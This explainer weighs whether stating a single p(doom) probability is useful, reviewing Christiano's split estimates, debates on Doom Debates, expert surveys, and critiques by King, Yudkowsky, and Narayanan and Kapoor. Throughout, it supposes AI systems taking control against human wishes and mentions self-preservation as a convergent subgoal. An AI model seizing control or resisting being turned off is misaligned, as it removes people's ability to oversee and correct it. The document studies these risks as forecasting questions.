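# Whether a single p(doom) probability is a useful thing to report

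## What p(doom) means, and why Paul Christiano gave several numbers

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe for humanity, usually given as one percentage. Since 2023, AI researchers, executives and journalists have shared their percentages in interviews and on podcasts, with answers from nearly zero to above 99%. People who ask for a p(doom) often don't specify which outcomes count as doom or how soon they would have to happen. Researchers disagree about whether the percentage is useful, and much of that disagreement begins with what the question means.

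A p(doom) is a credence, a number that expresses how strongly someone believes something. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer for newcomers, contrasts this with a measured frequency, or base rate. A p(doom) of 20% does not mean that doom followed in a fifth of comparable past cases. The word "doom" also does not mean that the catastrophe is inevitable, since a p(doom) of 20% leaves an 80% chance that it won't happen.

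A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is the case. The difference between conditional and overall probabilities matters for p(doom) because people expect each other to react to danger. Someone might think an AI catastrophe is very likely if nobody tries to prevent it, but fairly unlikely overall because they expect people to try. They could give either number when asked for their p(doom).

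"Doom" can mean several outcomes. Extinction is the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe, a concept from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. It includes extinction but also outcomes that people survive. *Disambiguating Doom* (2010), an early attempt to separate the meanings, gives eternal dystopia as an example of an outcome that people survive. It also points out that billions of people could die and humanity still recover, which would be neither extinction nor an existential catastrophe. AI takeover means that AI systems gain control over the world against human wishes. The systems might then kill everyone, or they might leave people alive with no say in what happens next.

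### Where the term came from

The earliest known uses of "p(doom)" came from a sceptic, the programmer Tim Tyler. In a May 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong, he wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), by which he meant the probability of the world ending from any cause. He suspected they wanted attention. In 2010 he used the term again to complain that an organisation asking for donations to save the world is a poor source for an estimate.

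A reader who later searched for the phrase found no uses between Tyler's comments and late 2021, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in a series of discussions hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) records his long exchange there with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. Nobody seems to have established whether Shah coined the term independently or picked it up in conversation. The term reached the wider public in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and then GPT-4, when well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about AI and reporters began to ask for numbers.

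### Christiano's numbers

Paul Christiano was among the people they asked. He had led OpenAI's work on language model alignment, or getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. On 22 April 2023 the podcast Bankless (2023) released a two-hour interview with him, including a chapter titled "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI". Five days later he published a short post, "My views on 'doom'". He explained in a comment that he had quoted a few numbers on a podcast and seen some people misinterpret them. He did not name the podcast, but given the dates it was probably Bankless.

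Christiano began with two distinctions that he found people kept missing. The first is between dying and having a bad future, because he thought there was a good chance that AI systems would take over without killing everyone. The second is between dying from AI itself and dying soon afterwards from something else. If AI speeds up technological change in general, a war fought with new weapons might kill most people a few years later. He would not describe that as death "from AI", although he doubted that the difference would comfort anyone.

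He then gave three totals and split each one.

Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, which he split into two parts. He gave 15% to a takeover by AI that humans build, including any takeover that happens before human mental labour is basically obsolete. He gave the other 7% to a later takeover, in which the AI that humans build doesn't take over but goes on to build smarter AI that does.

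Christiano gave a 20% probability that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, meaning AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete. He told a reader that "most" meant more than half. The 20% was made up of 11% from AI takeover and 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism.

His largest total, 46%, was the probability that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years. It consists of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other ways of going wrong during a period of very fast change, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, or people driving themselves crazy.

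Adding the three totals gives 88%, which is not the probability of anything. The outcomes overlap. The 11% for mass death through takeover lies inside both the 22% and the 20%, and the 46% already contains every case in the other two totals. To get the chance of takeover or mass death, one adds 22 and 20 and takes away the 11 that both include, which leaves 31%. The same figures become easier to read after a split into outcomes that cannot happen together:

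| Outcome | Probability | Totals that include it |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most humans die within ten years | 11% | 22%, 20% and 46% |
| AI takeover, but most humans do not die within ten years | 11% | 22% and 46% |
| Most humans die without a takeover | 9% | 20% and 46% |
| The future is damaged in some other way | 15% | 46% |
| None of these | 54% | none |

The second and last rows are calculated by subtraction; Christiano did not state them. The table also makes his views look more precise than they were. In adding up the 46%, he called the 9% for most humans dying "additional extinction probability". When a reader pressed him, he conceded that he had been imprecise and had treated the two as roughly equal. He also put no ten-year limit on takeover. When asked about this, he said that almost all of his takeover probability fell within ten years of powerful AI, and that his views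 were not precise enough to tell the difference.

All of these percentages depend on when powerful AI arrives, and the post gives no date for that. The ten years after it arrives could end in 2040 or in 2070.

### Overall and conditional probabilities

Every headline number in Christiano's post is an overall probability, though with so many percentages, they are easy to mistake for conditional forecasts. When a reader asked whether the figures assumed that nobody would work on prevention, Christiano replied that they were all-things-considered estimates that already allowed for people doing their best.

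Christiano counted every AI takeover as a damaged future, so his totals imply that the probability of takeover given a damaged future is 22/46, or about 48%. In slightly more than half of the damaged futures, then, AI systems had not taken control. One reader asked him what to call the 46%, since by Christiano's account most of it did not come "from AI". The same reader had thought Christiano's number was closer to 20% than to 50%, and found that it was nearer to the reader's own estimate of 80–90% than he had believed.

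Christiano's post alone supports saying that, if AI takes over, the chance that most people die is at least about half. Dividing his 11% for mass death by his 22% for takeover gives 50%, but a reader who had charted the figures pointed out that this does not strictly follow. The 11% counts only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while the 22% has no such limit. If there were, say, another 3% for takeovers that kill most people after the ten years are up, the right fraction would be 14/22, or 64%. Christiano's reply about timing does not resolve this, because a takeover in year eight could lead to most of the deaths in year fifteen.

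Another reader used the totals to compare Christiano with Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who had given a p(doom) of about 12% and at least a 9% chance of extinction by 2050. Buterin's figures imply at least a three in four chance that doom, if it happens, will be extinction by 2050. Christiano's totals put that chance below 20/46, or 43%. The reader guessed it was below 30%, because Christiano's 20% was for the death of most humans, not necessarily all, and powerful AI may arrive too late for the deaths to occur before 2050. Comparing 46% with 12% shows that Christiano thought disaster was far more likely than Buterin did, but not that he thought a disaster was much less likely to be a quick extinction.

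Christiano gave his own conditional figures in the comments. One reader argued that catastrophe was at least 95% likely unless society intervened effectively, and that the real uncertainty was whether society would do so. Christiano first put the chance of takeover at 50% with no policy effort to avoid it, compared with 22% overall. He then clarified that the 50% was for takeover by AI systems that humans build, if nobody makes any effort to avoid it, and corrected the matching overall figure to 15%. On those numbers, he expected human effort to remove more than two-thirds of that risk. He put the chance of eventual takeover at perhaps 80–90% if the lack of effort continued indefinitely and nothing else went wrong first.

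Christiano did not much trust these figures. Firms would make some effort just to have a product that works, so it is hard to say what "no effort" would look like, and he doubted that it described a coherent situation. The reader replied that his own 95% assumed that people do try, but that their efforts turn out to be inadequate. Although the two percentages rested on different conditions, Christiano still thought that they pointed to a real disagreement. He felt he had very little idea how serious a problem takeover would be, and the arguments that takeover was the strong default had not persuaded him. He added that anyone confident that the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover probabilities.

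### How seriously he took the figures

Christiano wrote that the numbers were best guesses meant to communicate what he believed, and that he had no calibrated model producing them. (If a model is calibrated, events it gives a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time.) He told readers to treat the percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". Rounding to one significant figure would turn 22% into 20%, so he was joking that even the first digit is doubtful.

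He also warned that his answer changed from day to day, usually without new evidence. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Those answers range from odds of about two to one against doom to about two to one in favour, a factor of four. A reader suggested that he report the average or usual range of his answers, since any one day's answer is like a single random draw.

Only Christiano's 15% estimate of the probability of takeover by human-built AI had much to do with his day job. He advised readers not to defer to him even on that estimate, and "definitely" not on the others.

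Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher who had joined the 2021 MIRI discussions, replied with his own quick numbers. He set aside 33% for what he called Knightian uncertainty, here the chance that events would fit none of his categories. He gave a tenth of the remaining 67% to an existential disaster through misuse of AI, and split the rest 60 to 40 between people solving alignment first and AI taking over first. That works out to 24% for takeover, 31% for doom of either kind, and 36% for things going fine.

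Ngo noticed that many of his figures were close to Christiano's. His 31% equals the probability of takeover or mass death that follows from Christiano's totals. He took the resemblance mostly as a sign of "the uninformativeness of explicit credences in this domain", and said he seldom bothered to produce them. He had also just read Christiano's list, so the match is poor evidence that either of them was right.

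Christiano largely agreed. He thought his credences added little beyond quantifying his basic stance, which he then described. He said that takeover could really happen and is not an exotic scenario. He also said that by the time powerful AI exists, the world will probably be changing so fast that a great deal will happen in the following ten years. Finally, he thought humanity is fairly robust against extinction but not against takeover or other failures. Ngo agreed with all of this.

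### The figures other people give for him

Public lists mostly give one number for Christiano, but the number varies from list to list. In March 2023, six weeks before the post, the blogger Scott Alexander put him at 10–20% in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), in a list that opens with the risk of human extinction. The April interview was reported with two different figures. Bankless told its readers that Christiano saw a 10–20% chance of misaligned AI leading to a catastrophic outcome for the human race. Fortune (2023) quoted him from the same podcast as putting the overall risk at up to "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level.

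The lower figure is close to Christiano's totals in the post for takeover and for mass death, and the higher one is close to his 46% probability of a damaged future.

Reference works now give different figures for Christiano's p(doom). Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, still gives about 10–20%. Wikipedia's table of p(doom) estimates gives 50%, dated 3 May 2023, and cites both the post and a newspaper story from that day. A footnote explains that the 50% refers to an irreversibly damaged future and gives about 20% each for takeover and human extinction, though Christiano's 20% was for most humans dying. A reader who looks only at the percentages will see the same figure for Christiano as for Emad Mostaque, the co-founder of the AI company Stability AI. If the table used Longterm Wiki's figure, Christiano's would match Elon Musk's instead.

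## The case for stating one number

Most people who defend asking for a p(doom) accept that one percentage leaves out a lot, but they think a rough answer is still worth having.

### Sorting people by their answers

Liron Shapira hosts Doom Debates, a podcast on which he asks guests for their p(doom) and then argues with them about it. He has conceded that if nearly everyone put the risk between 10% and 90%, arguing over whether it was 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. Some object to putting a probability on such an event at all, and others give a figure like 0.1%. Shapira therefore thinks the question yields about one bit of information, which is what one learns from the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. He considers it an important bit, and a good place to start a debate. (His arithmetic holds up. If a third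 of guests fall outside the range, finding out which side a guest is on is worth 0.92 bits.)

Shapira is just as relaxed about his own figure. In *Why I Started Doom Debates* (2026), a talk to people who make videos about AI, he put his p(doom) at about 50% and said that one could even use "the entire range" from 10% to 90%. Members of his audience gave their own numbers, all within that range. One person said 80%, but only if someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Another took 10–20% from well-known experts and a survey. Shapira's one bit therefore did not distinguish between members of this group, who were already concerned about AI.

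Stating a number was more useful in November 2025, when Shapira hosted a debate between Max Tegmark, a physicist who wants to ban superintelligence until people can control it, and Dean Ball, who helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan. They had argued for over an hour, much of it about drug regulation, before Shapira asked for their p(doom). Ball said 0.01% "or something like that", and Tegmark said over 90%. Shapira concluded that their policies were "totally downstream" of these probabilities, and that if both men moved to 25% or 40%, they would propose very similar policies.

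Ball and Tegmark gave figures for slightly different outcomes. Ball asked whether doom meant extinction, and Tegmark asked whether a permanent "1984" would count. Ball answered for AI systems taking over the world and killing large numbers of people, while Tegmark answered for humans losing control. Both were describing a future without new regulation, and Tegmark later said he was quite optimistic overall because he expected governments to step in. Shapira also repeated Ball's figure as 0.1%, ten times what Ball had said. But none of this comes close to explaining the gap between the figures, which reflects a real disagreement even though the question was loosely worded. Christiano thought takeover was about twice as likely as takeover with mass death, whereas Tegmark's number is some nine thousand times Ball's.

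It is less clear whether their policies follow from that disagreement. Ball had other reasons to oppose licensing AI. He thought that a regulator would lock in mistaken assumptions about the technology, that a board of interest groups might block a useful model to protect jobs, and that licensing made tyranny more likely. He could hold all three views with a p(doom) of 30%, though he would presumably give them less weight. His low p(doom) also depended partly on his doubt that any leading AI firm would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Someone who trusts companies that much has a reason to give a low p(doom) and a separate reason to want less regulation.

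In another episode, Shapira and his guest Liam Robins discussed policies that make sense at every level of p(doom). During the conversation, Robins raised his estimate from about 3% to 8%, which nearly triples the odds. Both figures are below 10%, so sorting guests by Shapira's range would not have shown the change.

*In partial defence of p(doom)*, a short post on LessWrong, uses a person's number to decide what to discuss with them next. If someone who builds AI at a leading company gives a figure below 1%, the post suggests explaining the basic arguments. If they say 80%, the two people already agree on the big picture and can discuss what someone in that job ought to do. The post grants that p(doom) is of little use when both people know the arguments. They would do better to discuss how the world might survive, and how likely various events are if others happen first.

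### Low numbers and unfamiliarity

The post's advice assumes that a person who answers below 1% probably hasn't encountered the arguments. Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), partly tests that assumption. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey.

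Field asked respondents how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". He did not ask anyone for a p(doom), despite the paper's title.

One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Field found a wider gap with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than humans. Among people who knew that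 term, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Unfamiliarity and low concern do go together in Field's sample, but that doesn't show who is right, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an example of this kind of self-selection. Before the event, held at Harvard, the audience's median answer for the probability of AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% band. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. The wording differed a little and more than two years had passed, but at least some of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

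Field also found that his most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others, so a sceptic could just as easily attribute their worry to ignorance.

To see whether reading could change people's minds, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a WIRED article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have raised concern. Views barely changed, and Field found no significant difference between the texts. However, five minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people got past that stage of the survey.

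Ball is an exception to the general rule. His figure is far below 1%, but he knew the argument that AI might rapidly improve itself and had an answer to it. A very low number is a good reason to ask what someone has read, but they may have read a lot.

### Numbers and words

Without a number, people use words such as "worried" or "high", which can hide even more than a number does. A climate scientist and an AI researcher might both call a risk high when only the researcher means that everyone will probably die. Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, reported an exercise in which 23 NATO officers assigned percentages to common phrases for likelihood. They often gave the same phrase very different percentages.

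Asking for a number can also reveal pessimism that people don't volunteer. Some AI safety researchers are cheerful in conversation and rarely mention how bad they think the situation is, perhaps because they have already said it many times or don't want to sound like propagandists. They say only "high" when asked how large the risk is, but they usually give a figure when asked for a p(doom), even if they complain about the question first.

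Stating numbers also lets anyone check whether a person's estimates are consistent. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. She also thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid, and says such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times her original figure. If she had said only that the risk was negligible, that an attack was unlikely and that it would worry her, nobody could have caught the error.

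But listeners may take a number more seriously than the speaker does. Dean Valentine (2026) argues in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that when a researcher at an AI company gives a 20% chance of AI killing everyone, people in AI safety circles hear something like "unlikely but far from impossible". Most other people hear an expert reporting the result of a well-understood procedure, because such procedures produce the percentages they are used to, such as rain forecasts and surgery odds. Valentine compares the researcher to a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the guess was sincere. Christiano was trying to prevent this misunderstanding when he joked about "0.5 significant figures", but such a warning helps only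 if it is repeated with the number.

### Deciding under risk

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI before anyone can measure the risk. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that they have to rely on rough probabilities. His title sums up a principle of risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

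Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. No large trials existed to settle the matter. Price thinks AI differs from this case only in degree. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and experts have to extract them from qualitative judgements. When doing nothing is itself one of the options, there is no alternative to using them. (Critics of p(doom) dispute whether a credence with no base rate behind it means anything.)

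Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, roughly one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. Ball's 0.01% is a thousand times higher. On Price's principle, then, Ball and Tegmark should both take the risk seriously, whichever of them is closer to the truth. Their numbers matter more for the next decision, how much to give up to reduce the risk.

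A low bar invites abuse, since anyone could block almost anything by describing a terrible enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny, but it is easy to claim a probability. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) criticises a related argument about the very long-term future, which holds that even a 1% chance of enormous stakes is enough to justify action. Thorstad points out that people can invent such scenarios without end, such as one in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. Most of these scenarios must have minute probabilities, because they can't all come true, so he wants evidence before granting any of them 1%. Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad criticises, replied that the 1% only illustrated how expected value works and that the carols were not remotely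 as credible as the claim he was defending, so he too doesn't think that writing down 1% makes it reasonable.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives an example of how a probability can guide a decision. He had agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. If they could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, he wrote, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, or one-thousandth of the world's population.

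Gowers's calculation depends on the change in the probability, not its level. Cutting the risk from 50% to 49.9% saves the same expected number of lives as cutting it from 0.2% to 0.1%. The level matters mainly because it limits how much the risk can be reduced. Someone who agrees with Ball's 0.01% can't believe that mathematicians will reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and removing all of it would save only about 800,000 expected lives. Gowers joined the panel while unsure how worried to be. But he thought the level would affect what he owed other people, and wondered whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe in a 30% risk within five years and made no big effort to reduce it.

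### A catchy phrase

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that p(doom) is vague and unsophisticated, but he defends it, saying it is catchy enough to get people thinking about existential risk, which they would otherwise ignore.

Events in September 2026 give him some support. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance above 10% within a decade. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) reported for Axios that questions about p(doom) were rising after a warning from Anthropic that week. The economist Tim Harford (2026), who is no admirer of the term, called it "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) saw the viral figure and looked up Wikipedia's page on the term. He then wrote in *P(doom)* that he worried most about what AI does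 to the people who use it.

It is hard to know how much of this attention came from the phrase. Hubinger also said plainly that AI could kill everyone, and he worked for a company that was building AI. His statement might have gone viral without any percentage.

Critics of the term reply that people can discuss AI risk without p(doom). Other ideas about AI have also spread widely, including *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how the next few years might go, and a graph by the evaluation organisation METR of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Both give people something more definite to discuss, but they are not exact substitutes, because a reader can follow METR's graph without considering whether humanity will survive. One critic has proposed a closer replacement, the question "How worried are you that superintelligent AI could wipe out human civilization?" It is about as easy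 to ask as "What's your p(doom)?", but people would usually answer with a word like "very" rather than a number.

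## The case against a single number

Some of the sharpest critics of p(doom) think AI may well kill everyone. They want people to take the danger seriously, and they think the number makes that harder.

### An undefined event

Isaac King (2024), who wants to slow AI down to prevent human extinction, called the term p(doom) "actively harmful" in *Stop talking about p(doom)*. He pointed out that different people use it for the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever humans can. Each definition leads to a different argument. People who disagree about the next ten years may be disagreeing about whether language models can ever become AGI. If both sides assume superintelligence is coming, they are more likely to disagree about how hard it is to control.

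One of King's readers described how two people could misunderstand each other's p(doom). Alice says hers is 90%, meaning that humans will very probably lose control to AI, though she isn't especially worried that it will kill them. Bob takes doom to mean extinction, so he asks why AI would kill everyone and gives 5%. He also thinks humans will very probably lose control, but he accepts that for the sake of progress. Alice concludes that Bob puts the chance of losing control at 5%, when he puts it at 95%. Both expect humans to lose control, but they disagree about whether that is acceptable, which neither has mentioned. Christiano commented on King's post that it is usually better to talk directly about the outcome one has in mind, such as extinction or takeover.

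Defenders of p(doom) reply that people can define the term when they use it. One defines his as the chance that everyone dies within a generation of superintelligence, and adds that he thinks other bad outcomes are likely too. Defenders also say that "I'm worried about AI" is no clearer than "my p(doom) is 50%". That's true, but people know that "worried" is imprecise, while they can exchange percentages without noticing that they mean different things.

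Defining the event can also show people what they disagree about. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and experts on various risks, and paid them to try to change each other's minds. One participant found arguing about a well-defined p(doom) frustrating, but learned that the main disagreement was over whether AI would transform the world this century.

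A definition works well in conversation. It is less reliable once other people start repeating the number, as Christiano's entry in Wikipedia's table shows.

### The same number for different reasons

Two people can define doom identically, report the same p(doom) and still want opposite policies. Suppose A thinks doom is 90% likely if AI development continues and impossible if governments halt it, and puts the chance of a halt at 5/9. A's p(doom) is therefore 4/9 of 90%, or 40%. B thinks doom is 40% likely either way, perhaps because B expects secret projects to continue despite a halt.

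| Person | Doom if AI is halted | Doom if it is not | Chance of a halt | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 90% | 5/9 | 40% |
| B | 40% | 40% | any | 40% |
| C | 0% | 90% | 8/9 | 10% |

A halt would remove all of A's risk but none of B's, so only A has a reason to campaign for one. That reason is strong, because each percentage point added to the chance of a halt lowers A's risk by 0.9 points.

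C agrees with A about AI and differs only in being more hopeful about politics. C's p(doom) is a quarter of A's, yet both would support the same treaty. Like C, some real people give a low number because they think humanity isn't stupid enough to charge ahead, and anyone who hears only the number may conclude that charging ahead is safe.

Avoiding the problem doesn't take long. One forum user put the chance that anyone will be alive in a hundred years at 7%, rising to 98% if all AI research magically stopped. From those two figures, readers can tell that the user is someone like A.

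Some critics also call the forecasts fatalistic, because they treat a choice as something outside people's control. One of them imagines telling his wife that there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years. She might take this as a sign that he doesn't believe in the marriage and reply that her own estimate is 14%, which would worry him. The heads of AI companies may do something similar when they predict that their rivals will never slow down. The rivals infer that the speaker doesn't expect cooperation and so probably doesn't intend to cooperate.

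Most people have little influence over the risk. One defender of p(doom) estimates that the difference between his best and worst possible choices would change it by less than 0.01 percentage points, so he sees no harm in forecasting it. Critics answer that people act in groups, and that by the same reasoning hardly anyone should vote. But forecasts of whether one's side will win a war, or whether hospitals will cope with an epidemic, are useful even though the outcomes depend on what everyone does. People can also work towards an outcome they don't expect, as a school football team can play to win against professionals. The charge that giving a p(doom) is fatalistic seems fair mainly against people whose predictions others will act on, such as a company's chief executive or a head of state.

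### Conclusions without reasons

A number can be accurate and still leave out what people most need to know. Harford retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but hadn't thought seriously about what form the computers would take. Even a perfect forecast would not have shown that customers would want laptops and game consoles.

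P(doom) can also hide good news. Suppose a pessimist thinks extinction is 99 times as likely as survival. He then learns of a promising way to make AI safer, and his odds fall to 9 to 1. His p(doom) is still 90%, which sounds like a reason to despair, even though the evidence he found cut his odds of doom by a factor of 11. Someone who started at 50% and found the same evidence equally convincing would drop to about 8%. Asking the pessimist what changed his mind would be far more useful than asking for his p(doom).

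Averaging many people's numbers can also mislead, because the guesses may not be independent. Suppose two people are guessing how many beans are in a jar. The first writes down 1,000. The second privately thinks 5,000 but sees the first guess and sensibly settles on 3,000. Their written guesses average 2,000, although their private ones average 3,000. The first person's guess has three-quarters of the weight in the written average, because it also accounts for half of the second person's answer. Experts on AI often read each other's estimates. Ngo, for example, had just read Christiano's figures when he produced his own.

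People can be asked for their p(doom) before they adjust for other people's views, but that figure can be very far from the one they give after adjusting. One critic says that when he tries to tell a concrete story in which superintelligence goes well, he fails, so in that sense his p(doom) is 100%. It is much lower once he allows for his own ignorance. A list with one figure per person doesn't show which kind of figure each person gave.

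*In partial defence of p(doom)* concedes that people copy each other, but its author thinks they would do so even if nobody stated a probability. The post also argues that stating a number can start a discussion, since the natural response is to ask why. Scott Alexander takes a similar view. He compares "Yoshua Bengio's p(doom) is 20%" with "climatologists believe global warming is real". Neither statement is an argument, but a listener learns from each that someone knowledgeable has arguments worth reading. This is a good reason to quote Bengio's estimate, but it doesn't justify averaging his estimate with those of other people who have read his work.

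### The number as a badge

Yudkowsky objects to the use of p(doom), although he appears near the top of most lists of estimates, usually at 95% or more. In a thread reprinted in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he complained that he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates for the arrival of AGI at parties, and that just when they seemed to be listening, they invented p(doom) to trade instead.

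He had five objections to using a single number. First, a useful probability of doom should depend on what people do. Second, people who give the same number may have wildly different ideas of how AI will develop. Third, the figures are very rough, and forcing intuitions into that form "may do violence to your own mind", so he doesn't do it. Fourth, most people lack the basic training in calibration they would need to give a meaningful answer. Fifth, he thought people were using the number as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think calmly about the questions behind it. He suggested instead asking which policy would prevent extinction.

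One reader blamed the habit on an earlier post by Yudkowsky that described humanity's chances in terms of odds. Yudkowsky answered that the post was about improving the odds and never gave an absolute number. Another reader thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk of takeover without ever giving an overall estimate, especially for someone with opinions as strong as Yudkowsky's.

King had made the same complaint about group identity. He thought p(doom) had become a password for people worried about AI, who celebrated when anyone powerful used it, and an easy target for everyone else. He recalled a joke on Twitter that a p(doom) that was too low could now get someone banned from the effective altruists' cuddle pile, though he couldn't find it again. Another critic complained that the numbers push people apart, because people with a high p(doom) often say that people with a low one should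 be ignored, and vice versa.

The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda refused to give his p(doom) when an interviewer asked for it. He wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and he thought that when people routinely ask each other for quick guesses, the guesses start to seem more important than they are.

None of these critics counted how often people dismiss each other over a number or compared p(doom) with other ways of asking. King called his own post "complete speculation", based on a lot of arguing on Twitter. One reader replied that believing AI might kill everyone marks someone's side a thousand times more strongly than using the term does. King disagreed, because he thinks people react to familiar phrases more than to ideas. His example was that people will hate anyone who speaks well of eugenics but take embryo selection seriously. If he is right, new wording would help a little,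 but people would still reveal their side as soon as they explained what they believed.

### Whether anyone can know it

The arguments so far could apply even to an estimate worth knowing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has such an estimate.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no records of AI wiping out a species like ours. Narayanan and Kapoor think the proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, are no evidence about whether humans will lose control of a superintelligence. Scientists can estimate how often a catastrophic asteroid impact should occur without records of one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out the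 rate of larger ones. Nobody has a tested model like that for technology and politics.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. After that, the middle half of the AI experts still put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave estimates close to zero.

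It might seem sensible to trust whoever has the better record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record can't reveal who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never says less than 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times over. Yet by a standard measure of accuracy, the Brier score, they calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts each to be 95% sure of the first coming out ahead. (The total is so large partly because the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, around 100,000 would be enough, which is still far more than anyone is likely to make.)

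Narayanan and Kapoor aim this argument at governments. They don't object to such forecasts in academic work, and think the forecasts may help companies. But they think that when a government restricts what people can do, for instance by stopping firms from releasing AI models openly, it must justify the restriction to those people, and that a guess doesn't justify it.

A few months before their essay, Alexander had defended probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argued that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much someone knows. A coin known to be fair has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that is probably biased in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a probability can ask.

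Alexander also pointed to Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. When they say that a president has a 17% chance of being impeached, a trader who relies on that figure will do better over time than one who picks a number at random. That figure behaves just as the probability of impeachment would. For anyone who still refuses to call it a probability, Alexander offered the word "shmrobability", and he gave 20% as his shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

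Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about politics, but he thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held view. He argues that someone who knew nothing would have to put the chance of doom at 50%. Most people find that absurd, which he takes as a sign that they do know something, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world.

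He makes a good case that one-off events can have meaningful probabilities. But Samotsvety earned its reputation on questions that were settled fairly soon, so its success is weak evidence that anyone is good at forecasting extinction. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes this point and also rejects the shmrobability. People should stop using the number to calculate expected value if it is only a rough guide, and it should be testable if it is a serious input to policy.

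Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion also has a gap. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, but if nobody knows the probability, it could be high. One critic of the essay asked why not recommend policies that would be worthwhile even in that case.

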